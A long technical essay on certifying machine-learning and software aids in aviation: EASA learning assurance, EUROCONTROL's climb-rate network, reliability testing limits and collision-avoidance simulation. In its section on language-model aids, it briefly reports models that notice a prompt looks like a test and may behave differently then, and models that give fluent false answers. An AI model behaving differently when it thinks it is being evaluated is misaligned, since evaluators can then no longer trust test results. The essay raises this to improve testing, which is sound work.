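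Level A has the strictest coverage rule. Suppose that, only in live mode, the tool blanks the heading if the position is old or its time stamp is invalid. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to satisfy the rule.

| Test | Position old? | Time stamp invalid? | Live mode? | Does the tool blank the heading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
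| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the age of the position, tests 2 and 3 only in the time stamp, and tests 1 and 4 only in the mode. The result changes within each pair, so if a programmer had left out one of the conditions, at least one of the four tests would fail.

Code coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the existing code. It cannot reveal a missing requirement, so it can reach 100 per cent even if everyone overlooked a hazard.

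### Why code has no failure rate

A software level in DO-178C indicates how much checking people did on the software. DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not provide a failure rate that engineers can use in a safety assessment.

Any such rate would depend on where people use the software. Suppose the heading tool miscalculates the age of a position when the clock passes midnight. A centre that works through the night will encounter the fault every night, while a centre that runs the same code but closes at ten will never encounter it.

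Engineers treat any wrong output from conventional software as an error to find and correct, or at least to record and justify. For trained models, they have to set an acceptable percentage of wrong answers in advance, which they do not normally do for conventional software.

### Where the trace breaks

EASA's concept paper includes a use case from EUROCONTROL, whose Network Manager looks for parts of European airspace that will have too much traffic. To do this, it predicts each flight's path in three dimensions and time. The older calculation took climb and descent rates from a table of aircraft performance. EUROCONTROL trained a neural network to predict them more accurately. The network's ten listed inputs include the aircraft type, the operator, the airports' coordinates and the altitude band.

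The network has six hidden layers of 64 to 512 units each. Its connections have about half a million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A reviewer can't trace an individual weight to a requirement it serves. Changing one slightly might shift many predictions but wouldn't violate any particular requirement.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) identifies a gap in current certification, which is that the machine develops the lowest level of the design in a trained model, and nobody can trace that level directly to what the function needs. In conventional software, people design the code for other people to understand and audit, and they can trace it to functional requirements.

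Engineers learn little about a trained neural network from structural coverage. The program that runs the network carries out nearly the same multiplications for every input, so a single test, such as predicting one aircraft's climb rate, can execute every statement without showing how the network performs on other inputs.

EASA concludes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. It therefore proposes learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the resulting model. Conventional methods still apply to the system around the model and to the code that runs it.

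In learning assurance, developers expect the model to make some errors. They measure the size and frequency of those errors, and safety assessors must then determine whether the operation can tolerate them. The measurements are useful only if the test data resemble the data the model will receive in service.

### Operating conditions and requirements

The team first derives the operational design domain, the list of conditions in which the system is designed to operate, from the concept of operations. EASA expects experts in both the operation and the model to review this list. The evidence from this step is the reviewed list and the requirements for safety, performance and interfaces.

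In the climb-and-descent use case, EUROCONTROL removed what it calls yo-yo flights, which climb and descend several times, from the training and test data because they made the model worse. This is a reasonable way to improve the model for ordinary flights. But the Network Manager still has to predict the paths of yo-yo flights, and the model has been neither trained nor tested on them. The domain should therefore exclude these flights, and the system should send them to the older calculation.

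The requirements need the same scrutiny. One requires the network's software to handle up to 100 requests a second, but EUROCONTROL estimates that its systems calculate about 300 million trajectories a day, or roughly 3,500 a second. These figures can both be right if many copies of the software run in parallel or if most calculations do not use the network. A reviewer should ask which explanation applies, because a slow prediction is one of the failures in the safety analysis.

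### Data requirements

Developers next set requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling and protection against corruption, and for how complete and representative the data must be. The evidence includes the list of sources, the results of checks against each requirement, and a record of every operation on the data, detailed enough for someone else to repeat the operation.

EUROCONTROL used flight records from January 2018 to September 2020. Its scripts are under configuration control, so staff can reproduce the processed data. It calculated the climb rates from successive recorded positions and smoothed them with a moving average, because the raw rates were noisy. The "actual" rates that the network learned are therefore estimates too, and smoothing can hide brief but real changes.

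EUROCONTROL also removed samples with implausible climb rates. According to the use case, the limit was 1,000 feet per minute and the step removed about 0.1 per cent of 400 million samples. These figures are hard to reconcile, because airliners routinely climb at more than 2,000 feet per minute after take-off. The limit is probably a misprint or in a different unit. If it were correct, the network would have learned nothing about normal fast climbs. A reviewer with a complete processing record could settle the question by checking the script.

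Completeness is harder to establish. One method in the concept paper divides each parameter into ranges and counts the samples in every combination. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give ten billion combinations. The use case has about 370 million samples after cleaning, which would cover less than 4 per cent of the combinations even if no two samples fell into the same one. Many of the empty combinations are impossible, such as a light propeller aircraft at an airliner's cruising altitude, but someone has to decide which ones are impossible.

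For the final check, EASA asks developers to cover all pairs of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, which gives a manageable 4,500 combinations if each parameter has ten values. This check would show whether the data include a certain aircraft type at a certain airport, but it could miss a problem that appears only with that type at that airport in summer. EASA's research project on approving machine learning found that, in most cases, completeness needs extensive expert judgement.

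EUROCONTROL argues that the archive is complete because it covers a long period and thousands of people use it every day. Daily use is good evidence that the archive has few gross errors, but those users may never need the rare combinations that a trained model could get wrong.

### Separate data sets and the training record

Developers divide the data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and settings, and reserve the test set for measuring the performance of the chosen version. The evidence is a record of how the data were divided and a check that the sets are independent. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the other two sets.

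EUROCONTROL set aside a random 5 per cent of its samples for testing and used 20 per cent of the remainder for validation. It reports 25 million test samples, although 5 per cent of 370 million is 18.5 million. The samples may also not be independent. The Network Manager handles about 30,000 flights a day, or around 30 million over the period, which gives about a dozen samples per flight. If EUROCONTROL drew individual samples rather than whole flights, nearly every flight in the test set also appeared in the training set. The test would then measure how well the network fills gaps in flights that were partly in its training data, which is easier than predicting a new flight. Dividing the data by flight, or better by date, would avoid this.

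Developers must also avoid using the test set to make design decisions. According to the use case, EUROCONTROL chose the loss function, the formula that training minimises, because it appeared to give the best results on the test set. If that wording is exact, EUROCONTROL used the test set partly as a validation set, and the final score may slightly overstate the model's performance. EASA warns that changing a model after a poor test result can invalidate the test set, in which case developers may need to collect a new one.

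The training record should let someone else repeat the training. It includes the model's structure, the settings, the starting values, the software and hardware, and learning curves showing how the error fell. Developers also record any later simplification of the model and its effect. EUROCONTROL documented the layers, the loss function, the method for setting initial weights and a learning curve.

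### Generalisation

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new cases as on the cases it learned from. EASA asks for a bound on the difference, with a stated confidence. One well-known bound from statistical learning theory is

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here G is the gap between error in training and error in service, N is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

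Suppose the error is the share of wrong answers, δ is 5 per cent and d is 500,000, about the number of weights in the climb-rate network. With one million examples, G is less than 0.83. A model that was wrong 1 per cent of the time in training could be wrong 84 per cent of the time in service without contradicting the bound. With 281 million independent examples, about the size of EUROCONTROL's training set, the bound on G is still 0.11. For deep networks, d can be much larger than the number of weights, which loosens the bound further.

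EASA acknowledges that for large models such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. It allows developers to derive a bound from a large separate test set instead, because that bound does not depend on model size. With 10,000 independent test cases, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. The bound applies only to cases drawn from the same conditions as the test set.

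The evidence from this step is the calculated bound, its assumptions and a comparison with the test results. A team with limited data may find this the hardest evidence in the process to produce.

### Stability and robustness

EASA distinguishes a model's stability from its robustness. A stable model gives similar outputs when its inputs change slightly, for example because of sensor noise. A robust model still behaves acceptably in adverse conditions, including at the edges of its domain and with inputs outside it. Developers produce test cases and results for both properties and repeat the tests on the deployed version.

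The test cases should include adversarial inputs, which a person or program selects to make the model fail. Mathematical proof might eventually replace some of this testing, but EASA notes that such methods appear limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof might show that the prediction barely changes when one aircraft's speed varies by a few knots, but give no information about a different aircraft.

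When EUROCONTROL described the use case, it had not yet investigated robustness but planned to test abnormal inputs, such as an unknown airport or aircraft type. Both will occur in service, because manufacturers introduce new types and the archive ends in 2020. Without those tests, it is unclear whether the network's climb rates for such inputs would be slightly or wildly wrong.

### Checking the deployed model

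Developers usually train a model on one computer system and run it on another. They remove the parts needed only for training, convert the file and may also reduce the precision of the numbers. Each step can change the model's predictions. EASA therefore expects a list of the conversions, an analysis of the differences between the two systems, and a comparison of the trained and deployed models on the same test data, with a stated tolerance.

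EUROCONTROL trained its network with Python tools in the cloud, then called it through a C library from an operational system on its own servers. The library rescales each input before the network uses it, so it also needs the average and spread of that input in the training data. If an engineer installed an old file of averages, every prediction could be wrong even though the weights were correct. Comparing only the weights' checksums would not detect this error, but comparing predictions would.

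The hardware may also cause difficulty. Large networks usually run on graphics processors, and EASA states that existing guidance does not account for some of these processors' characteristics, such as complex interference between tasks. Using an ordinary processor may make the aid slower but easier to justify to the regulator.

To verify the deployed network, EUROCONTROL replayed past days through its traffic system with the old and the new calculation.

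| Replayed day | Improvement in the average | Improvement in the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| 10 August 2020 | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| 18 December 2020 | 4.6% | 8.5% |

The results are consistent, and all show an improvement. But the use case does not define the quantity measured or give its unit, so the table cannot show how much an improvement of 5 per cent matters to anyone managing traffic. The February and August days fall within the period that supplied the training data. The December day, the only one outside that period, had the smallest improvement. One day is not enough to establish a decline, but it would be easy to look for one by replaying several more days from after September 2020.

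### Monitoring inputs and falling back

Even a well-tested model can receive inputs it was not designed for. EASA requires developers to specify how the system will detect that it has left its operational design domain, how it will recognise data unlike its training data, and what it will record. The evidence consists of these specifications, along with tests showing that the monitoring works.

EUROCONTROL's library can check inputs and replace invalid ones with acceptable values. This keeps the software running but can hide the problem. If the library replaced an unknown aircraft type with a common one, the network would return a believable climb rate for the wrong aircraft, and a check on the output might not catch the error. Using the older calculation for that flight would be safer.

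The older calculation, based on the performance table, remains available. The system must check each prediction against set criteria, measure how long it takes, and switch to the table when necessary. This fallback is the strongest part of the safety argument because controllers and planners have used the older method for years. It also allowed EUROCONTROL to propose the least demanding of the four software assurance levels for ground systems.

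The fallback takes over only when the system detects a bad prediction, so a wrong but plausible rate can go undetected. The network also shares memory and processors with the rest of the system, and EUROCONTROL acknowledges in its analysis that running out of these resources would affect the other processes. For speed, the network runs inside the same process as the trajectory calculation, so a crash in its library could stop both the old method and the new one.

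The analysis makes the doubtful assumption that the network cannot give incorrect rates for several flights in succession, on the grounds that testing would have revealed such a fault. A new aircraft type or a corrupted input file could still affect many flights at once. The system could check for this by continuously comparing the two calculations and raising an alarm when they begin to diverge.

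### Where the rules stand

No binding European aviation rule yet requires these steps for trained models in general. Concept Paper Issue 02 is guidance, which EASA can apply to an individual project through an agreement on how the project will show compliance. EASA has not yet finalised Proposed Issue 03.

EASA is developing the legal text separately. Its first regulatory proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the section of the European Union's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to aviation mainly through aviation's own regulations. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but when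 Ryan reported in September, EASA had not yet published that proposal or its responses to the comments.

The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* adds requirements for machine learning because the regulator found its existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for it. A special condition is used where existing requirements do not fit a new technology.

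The US Federal Aviation Administration published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024 as a plan that creates no requirements. The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. EASA is stricter about learning systems, and under Issue 02 it will not accept a model that continues to learn in service.

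Both authorities expect to rely on an industry standard, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. Their joint committee has worked on the subject since 2019. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stay fixed after training. Developers may not use it for aircraft functions above level C. It also leaves out human factors and information security.

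In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026 and shows a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked examples should follow in June 2027. A team that starts work now should expect the details to change and keep its raw data and scripts, so that it can redo its analyses to meet the final requirements.

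### Objections and replies

The European Cockpit Association's objection, that only humans should decide, is about authority rather than evidence. EASA shares part of this concern. It told Asia-Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the person's role has to be workable in abnormal conditions. But NPA 2025-07 also covers systems that work cooperatively with people, and EASA's definition of cooperation allows some automatic decisions, which is incompatible with the Association's position.

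Developers can find it difficult to produce the amount of evidence required. In Issue 02, EASA observes that aviation's safety standards push some applicants from machine learning back to AI built on explicit knowledge and rules. This may be the better engineering choice when people can describe a function in rules, because reviewers can trace them. But nobody has a workable set of rules for recognising a runway in a camera image, so the choice there is between a trained model and no aid.

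EASA responds that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. AIN reports that the proposal also allows controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. EASA also argues that some AI applications make aviation safer, so refusing them would forgo a safety benefit. That is a fair point, but the benefit has to be shown for each aid. EUROCONTROL's replays show better predictions, but they do not show fewer accidents.

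The first ballot on the joint standard produced about 1,800 comments. The committee has responded to the uncertainty by keeping the first edition narrow. This postpones the hardest question, which is what evidence would justify using a trained model whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Aids built on general language models

Some developers want to build aids on general language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Such an aid might answer a pilot's question about the aircraft manual or summarise notices about closed runways. The first issue of the joint standard does not fit these models because their training goes well beyond labelled examples, and Issue 02 leaves them for later. But Issue 02 has rules for trained models that a developer buys ready-made, and these indicate what evidence would be missing for an aid built on a general language model.

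| Evidence | Rule for a bought-in model | If the supplier discloses neither data nor training |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Applies | The buyer can define the task, but free text has no simple ranges |
| Three separate data sets | Does not apply; the buyer needs only a test set | The buyer cannot tell whether the test questions were in the training data |
| Requirements for the training process | Do not apply | Nothing to produce |
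| Training record, generalisation bound, stability of training | The supplier's documents may be enough; if not, the rules apply in full | The buyer cannot meet them |
| Performance and robustness of the deployed model | Applies | The buyer can test this |
| Match between trained and deployed model | Applies | The buyer has no trained version to compare |
| Unused functions | The buyer must identify them and prepare to switch them off | The model has thousands of abilities that the buyer cannot separate |

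A buyer that did not train the model is exempt from only two of these steps. The training record and the generalisation bound are still required, and secrecy does not excuse leaving them out. If the buyer adapts a general model with its own data, EASA applies all the learning objectives.

The buyer has to rely on testing, which language models make harder in two ways. They often produce a fluent answer when they lack the information, and leading models differ widely in how often they do so. Suppose an aid receives 1,000 questions about a manual and lacks the answer to 100 of them. If every guess is wrong, a model that guesses on half of those 100 gives 50 false answers, while one that guesses on one in twenty gives five. Both may answer the other 900 correctly and get the same accuracy score. The team should therefore count false answers separately, using the exact model and settings the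 crew will use.

The written reasoning of some recent models also includes remarks that a prompt looks like a test. If a model behaves differently when its reasoning contains such a remark, good test results may not carry over to service. Removing obvious signs of a test and using real recorded questions both help. The absence of a remark proves little about whether signs of a test affected the answer, since written reasoning can omit things that did. The supplier may also replace the model without changing its name, which would make the earlier results obsolete.

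These problems matter less when somebody checks all the output. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own qualification if people verify all its results independently. For example, an engineer could use a language model to draft test cases and review each one against the requirements. A pilot who asks about a warning light during an approach has no time for such a check. Her aid could use the language model only to find the right page and display the manufacturer's text unchanged. It might still show the wrong page, but she would be reading an approved procedure with its title at the top. The team could also test the search against a fixed list of pages.

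## What test hours and simulation can prove

Checks on code and training give reasons to expect few failures, but they do not produce a failure rate. Running the aid for a long time and counting the failures can show whether it meets a modest target. For the most demanding severity targets, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, this would take longer than any project has.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an aid fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

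P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

If an aid's failure rate λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, it has a 37 per cent chance of running for 100,000 hours without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that its failure rate is below λ. To claim a rate below λ with 95 per cent confidence, the team must run a failure-free test long enough that an aid with rate λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives λt = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the test must last about 3/λ hours.

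| Rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running day and night | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

One failure raises the total test time required to about 4.7/λ hours, and a second raises it to about 6.3/λ. For a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, these totals are 470,000 and 630,000 hours.

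The same rule works for equipment that acts only when called on, such as a reactor shutdown system, except that the team counts demands instead of hours. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of nuclear regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, gives about 50,000 as the number of failure-free tests needed to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand with 99 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, 30,000 tests would be enough.

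### What the rule assumes

The test must represent real use. If a centre runs its heading tool mostly at night, when the sector is quiet, 300,000 hours provide little evidence of how the tool performs in the evening peak. Hours in which the tool has nothing to do provide even less.

Failures must also be independent of one another. A hundred cases from the same stormy afternoon provide far less evidence than a hundred independent cases, as with the spacing aid's aircraft pairs.

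The aid has to stay the same throughout testing, because correcting a fault creates a new program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad correction could make the software worse by any amount. To be confident that a correction has not done so, the team has to run the new version for a long time too. An aid that is updated every three months may never accumulate enough hours on one version.

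Finally, the failure count is accurate only if every failure is detected. Testers use an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an output is right. For a heading, the oracle might be a second program that calculates the future distance between the aircraft. If that program shares a mistake with the tool, it will miss the failures the mistake causes, and the count will be too low.

An air traffic centre should also log false alarms and missed dangers separately from the first day, because it may be impossible to tell them apart later. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied safety monitors in self-driving cars whose logs recorded that a failure had occurred but not which of the two kinds it was. They found that assessors who tried to use such data cautiously could still reach dangerously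 optimistic conclusions.

### Why more testing does not rescue the smallest rates

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the ways a developer might try to avoid these test times. Their requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, is stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that failure rate, the expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

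Developers can instead extrapolate with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as they remove bugs and uses it to predict later rates. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six stages of debugging. The fitted curve implied that the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but the last of those bugs was so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

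Littlewood and Strigini explain why the returns from testing diminish. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain cause failures rarely, and removing each one improves reliability less. In the military command system they analysed, total test time was about 22 times the average time between failures at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th. A better reliability growth model would not help, because there is too little information about rare failures.

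A record without failures gives little assurance to someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After t hours without a failure, that person should expect a 50 per cent chance of another t hours without one. By the same formula, 1,000 hours without a failure give about a 91 per cent chance that the next 100 will also be free of failures. That may justify a short trial with safeguards, but it is far from enough for a fleet's lifetime.

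An aid's software may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can establish that by testing it before it enters service.

Aviation authorities rely on disciplined development, but the British nuclear regulator also asks for independent evidence that includes statistical testing, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. The regulator can ask for this because each protection system in a reactor usually has a moderate reliability target and is one of several layers. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software calls for "extreme caution" towards any claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system.

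In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on these arguments and rejected some people's reading of them as a defence of the aviation approach. On that reading, there is no point in asking for a measurement of 10⁻⁹ because nobody can make one. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, because what a team can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They are right that good practice doesn't prove a rate, even when the rate is too hard to measure.

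### The Bayesian reply

The zero-failure rule does not use what the team knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation starts from that knowledge, expressed as a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior), and revises those probabilities as test hours accumulate. Its result also has a more natural meaning, because it is the probability that the aid meets its target, whereas the 95 per cent in the zero-failure rule is how often a bad aid would fail the test.

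The danger lies in the prior. Few engineers could defend a complete curve of probabilities for every failure rate, and when a test produces no failures the answer depends heavily on that curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Among all the priors that fit this statement, the method then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a test without failures, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit λ becomes

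C = θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)]

The formula assumes that a good aid only just meets the goal and that a bad aid is only just worse than the limit, which is the kind of bad aid most likely to complete a test without a failure.

Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour and the developer aimed for 10⁻⁷.

| Confidence before the test that the goal was met | Failure-free hours needed for 95 per cent confidence in the limit |
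|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 297,000 |
| 80 per cent | 157,000 |
| 90 per cent | 75,000 |

Compared with the zero-failure rule, a prior of 50 per cent saves the team almost no test hours, while a prior of 90 per cent saves three quarters of them. Bishop and colleagues give a similar result for self-driving cars. Showing that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver takes 275 million fatality-free miles, but a strong prior reduces this to 69 million.

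For a limit of 10⁻⁹ and a goal of 10⁻¹¹, even the 90 per cent prior requires 755 million hours of testing. Someone who is already 95 per cent sure needs no testing, which is a reason to examine the basis for that confidence closely.

### What the prior must rest on

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing initial confidence in a system on the record of similar systems. If developers verified 50 earlier monitors in the same way and five showed a safety fault in long service, initial confidence that the next monitor has no such fault might be 90 per cent, reduced a little for doubts about the data. Simulation and the verification of simple safety components can add support.

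Companies seldom publish how often a verified program later proved faulty, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. They give a simple formula for a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects. With no other evidence, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore support a prior probability of 90 per cent that the ninth project will succeed. That figure holds only if the ninth project is like the others and the first eight are known to have succeeded. Nobody could know that the first eight had met a target of 10⁻⁹.

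Trained models make the problem harder. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests generalisation bounds as one possible source of a prior. But the classical bound for EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network was far too loose to give useful confidence that its error rate was small.

A strong claim also leaves some doubt, and the doubt can matter more than the claim. In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the probability of an accident per flight is at most 10⁻⁹, and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The upper bound on the risk of the next flight is then

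0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the one per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the claim to 10⁻¹² would barely change the bound, whereas raising confidence in the argument from 99 to 99.9 per cent would reduce it tenfold. The bound is a worst case, and 10⁻³ is an assumption, so the true risk may be much lower. Still, a team that can fund only one more piece of work should often choose to look for errors in its safety argument.

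### Simulating the rare moments

Most test hours are uneventful, and a simulation can skip them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives ten inputs a second, showing that it meets their reliability target would take over a million years of real-time testing. If it receives one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 months is enough. They doubted that many real-time systems could be tested this quickly, partly because somebody must also check the answers. Airborne collision avoidance comes fairly close to the second case, because it rarely has to intervene.

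TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a decision aid in airliners that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. If a collision threatens, it advises the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. When both aircraft have the equipment, the two units coordinate so that they do not send both crews the same way. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice differently, by looking it up in a table computed in advance. To build the table, engineers use probabilities to describe how aircraft might move, and a computer works out which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, counting both collisions and unnecessary alerts. RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2018.

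Analysts test such equipment on an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other:

1. They search radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that passed near each other.
2. From these pairs, they measure altitudes, speeds, turns, climb rates and how each changes over time.
3. They fit a model that preserves the relationships between these quantities, then use it to generate a large number of new encounters.
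4. A computer runs each encounter twice, once with the aid and once without.
5. The analysts count the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The second run simulates what would have happened if the crew had flown on instead of climbing in response to the alert. In real operation, nobody can observe that once the crew has climbed.

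The risk ratio is the collision risk with the aid divided by the risk without it. Suppose 2,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the aid. With the aid, 150 of these still do, and so do 50 others that would have ended safely. The ratio is 200/2,000, or 0.1. Analysts call the 150 unresolved and the 50 induced. They should report both, because causing a collision raises different questions from failing to prevent one.

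### How much depends on the pilots

ICAO's technical standards limit the risk ratio of the collision avoidance logic. The simulated pilots begin to respond five seconds after the first advice and manoeuvre at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

| The other aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance equipment | 0.18 |
| Has it, but its crew does not respond | 0.32 |
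| Has it, and its crew responds | 0.04 |

When both crews respond, the logic may leave no more than 4 per cent of the risk. If one crew ignores the advice, the limit is 32 per cent. That is higher than the limit when one aircraft lacks the equipment, probably because the two units have coordinated directions that work only if both aircraft manoeuvre.

These limits allow a rough estimate of the effect of pilots who do not respond. Assume that each crew ignores the advice with the same probability, independently of the other, and that the aid does nothing when both ignore it. If 10 per cent of crews ignore it, the combined ratio is

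0.81 × 0.04 + 0.18 × 0.32 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.10

If 20 per cent of crews do not respond to the aid, the figure is 0.17, and at 30 per cent it is 0.24. If one crew in ten does not respond, the collision risk is two and a half times what it would be with perfect responses. The estimate leaves out crews who do the opposite of what the aid advises, as one did before the collision over Überlingen in 2002.

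Sampling error is small by comparison. With 200 near mid-air collisions, chance alone would put the ratio of 0.1 roughly between 0.085 and 0.115. A longer run would narrow that range but would not correct a wrong assumption about pilots. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in their 2011 article that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the oracle are right.

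An encounter model built from one country's radar recordings may contain few of the encounters common in another, and one built from old recordings leaves out the effects of new routes and new kinds of aircraft. In its developers' simulations, ACAS X had a lower collision risk than TCAS II and gave fewer alerts. But the developers also used simulated encounters to adjust the logic, so a fair comparison needs a separate set of test encounters, preferably from a model that other people built.

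A risk ratio also only compares the risk of collision with the aid to the risk without it. To estimate how often collisions will occur, analysts need to know how often encounters happen and how many would end in collision without the aid. A study of the complete system also has to include faults outside the aid's logic, such as a transponder that reports the wrong altitude.

For the centre's heading tool, the equivalent test would generate conflicts from the sector's own radar records and run each one with and without the tool. The test would also need a model of the controller, based on measurements of how she responds.

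### Making a simpler part carry the claim

If nobody can show that a complex function is reliable enough, engineers can design the system so that safety depends less on that function. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design for self-driving vehicles, called doer, checker and fallback. The doer, often a trained model, proposes an action, and the checker approves or rejects it. If the checker rejects the action, a simple fallback brings the vehicle to a safe state.

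In the heading tool, the doer would be the model that chooses the heading. The checker could be a short program that projects both aircraft along straight lines and blanks any heading that would bring them closer than the radar minimum. Its code might be short enough for engineers to trace every line to a requirement, and perhaps to prove that it never lets through a heading that fails the check. The fallback is the controller working from the radar screen, with the existing collision warning as a backup.

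A limit on output is even simpler. For example, the software could display only turns of 40 degrees or less. This blocks the most extreme errors without having to recognise them, but it occasionally withholds a large turn that the controller needs.

Researchers disagree about how much a checker reduces the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues treat a simple, conventionally verified safety component as a good basis for a strong prior. Bishop and colleagues object that a checker's effectiveness cannot be estimated apart from the system it checks. Suppose the heading checker catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous proposals from the first version of the model. After retraining, the model may make fewer errors, but of a kind the checker would nearly always miss, such as headings that are safe if the other aircraft flies straight but dangerous if it starts a planned turn.

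Both positions can be right about different claims. If the radar positions are correct, a proof that the displayed heading always passes the straight-line check holds for every version of the model. The 999 in 1,000 figure has to be measured again after each retraining.

### Two channels and their shared causes

Two channels that can each prevent an accident seem to offer an easy way to a very small number. If each fails on one demand in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on one in 100 million:

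10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Thirty thousand failure-free tests of each channel would support the two smaller figures. To show 10⁻⁸ directly would take 300 million.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. They do not if some of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a faulty shared sensor or a mistake in a common requirement.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both channels fail | Compared with independence |
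|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | – |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 times worse |
| 1 per cent | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 times worse |
| 10 per cent | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 times worse |

At 1 per cent, the shared cause accounts for nearly the whole result, and making either channel better in other ways would hardly help.

Having separate teams write their own versions of a program does not remove the problem. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one input in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on 1 per cent of the hard inputs and on none of the rest, then each program fails on one input in 10,000. Even if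 the programs fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail together on one input in a million. That is 100 times as often as the one in 100 million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Testing also cannot establish that versions of a program fail independently at these levels of reliability. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions that fail together once in ten million hours would most likely show no joint failure in a century of testing. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) called claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence "not believable".

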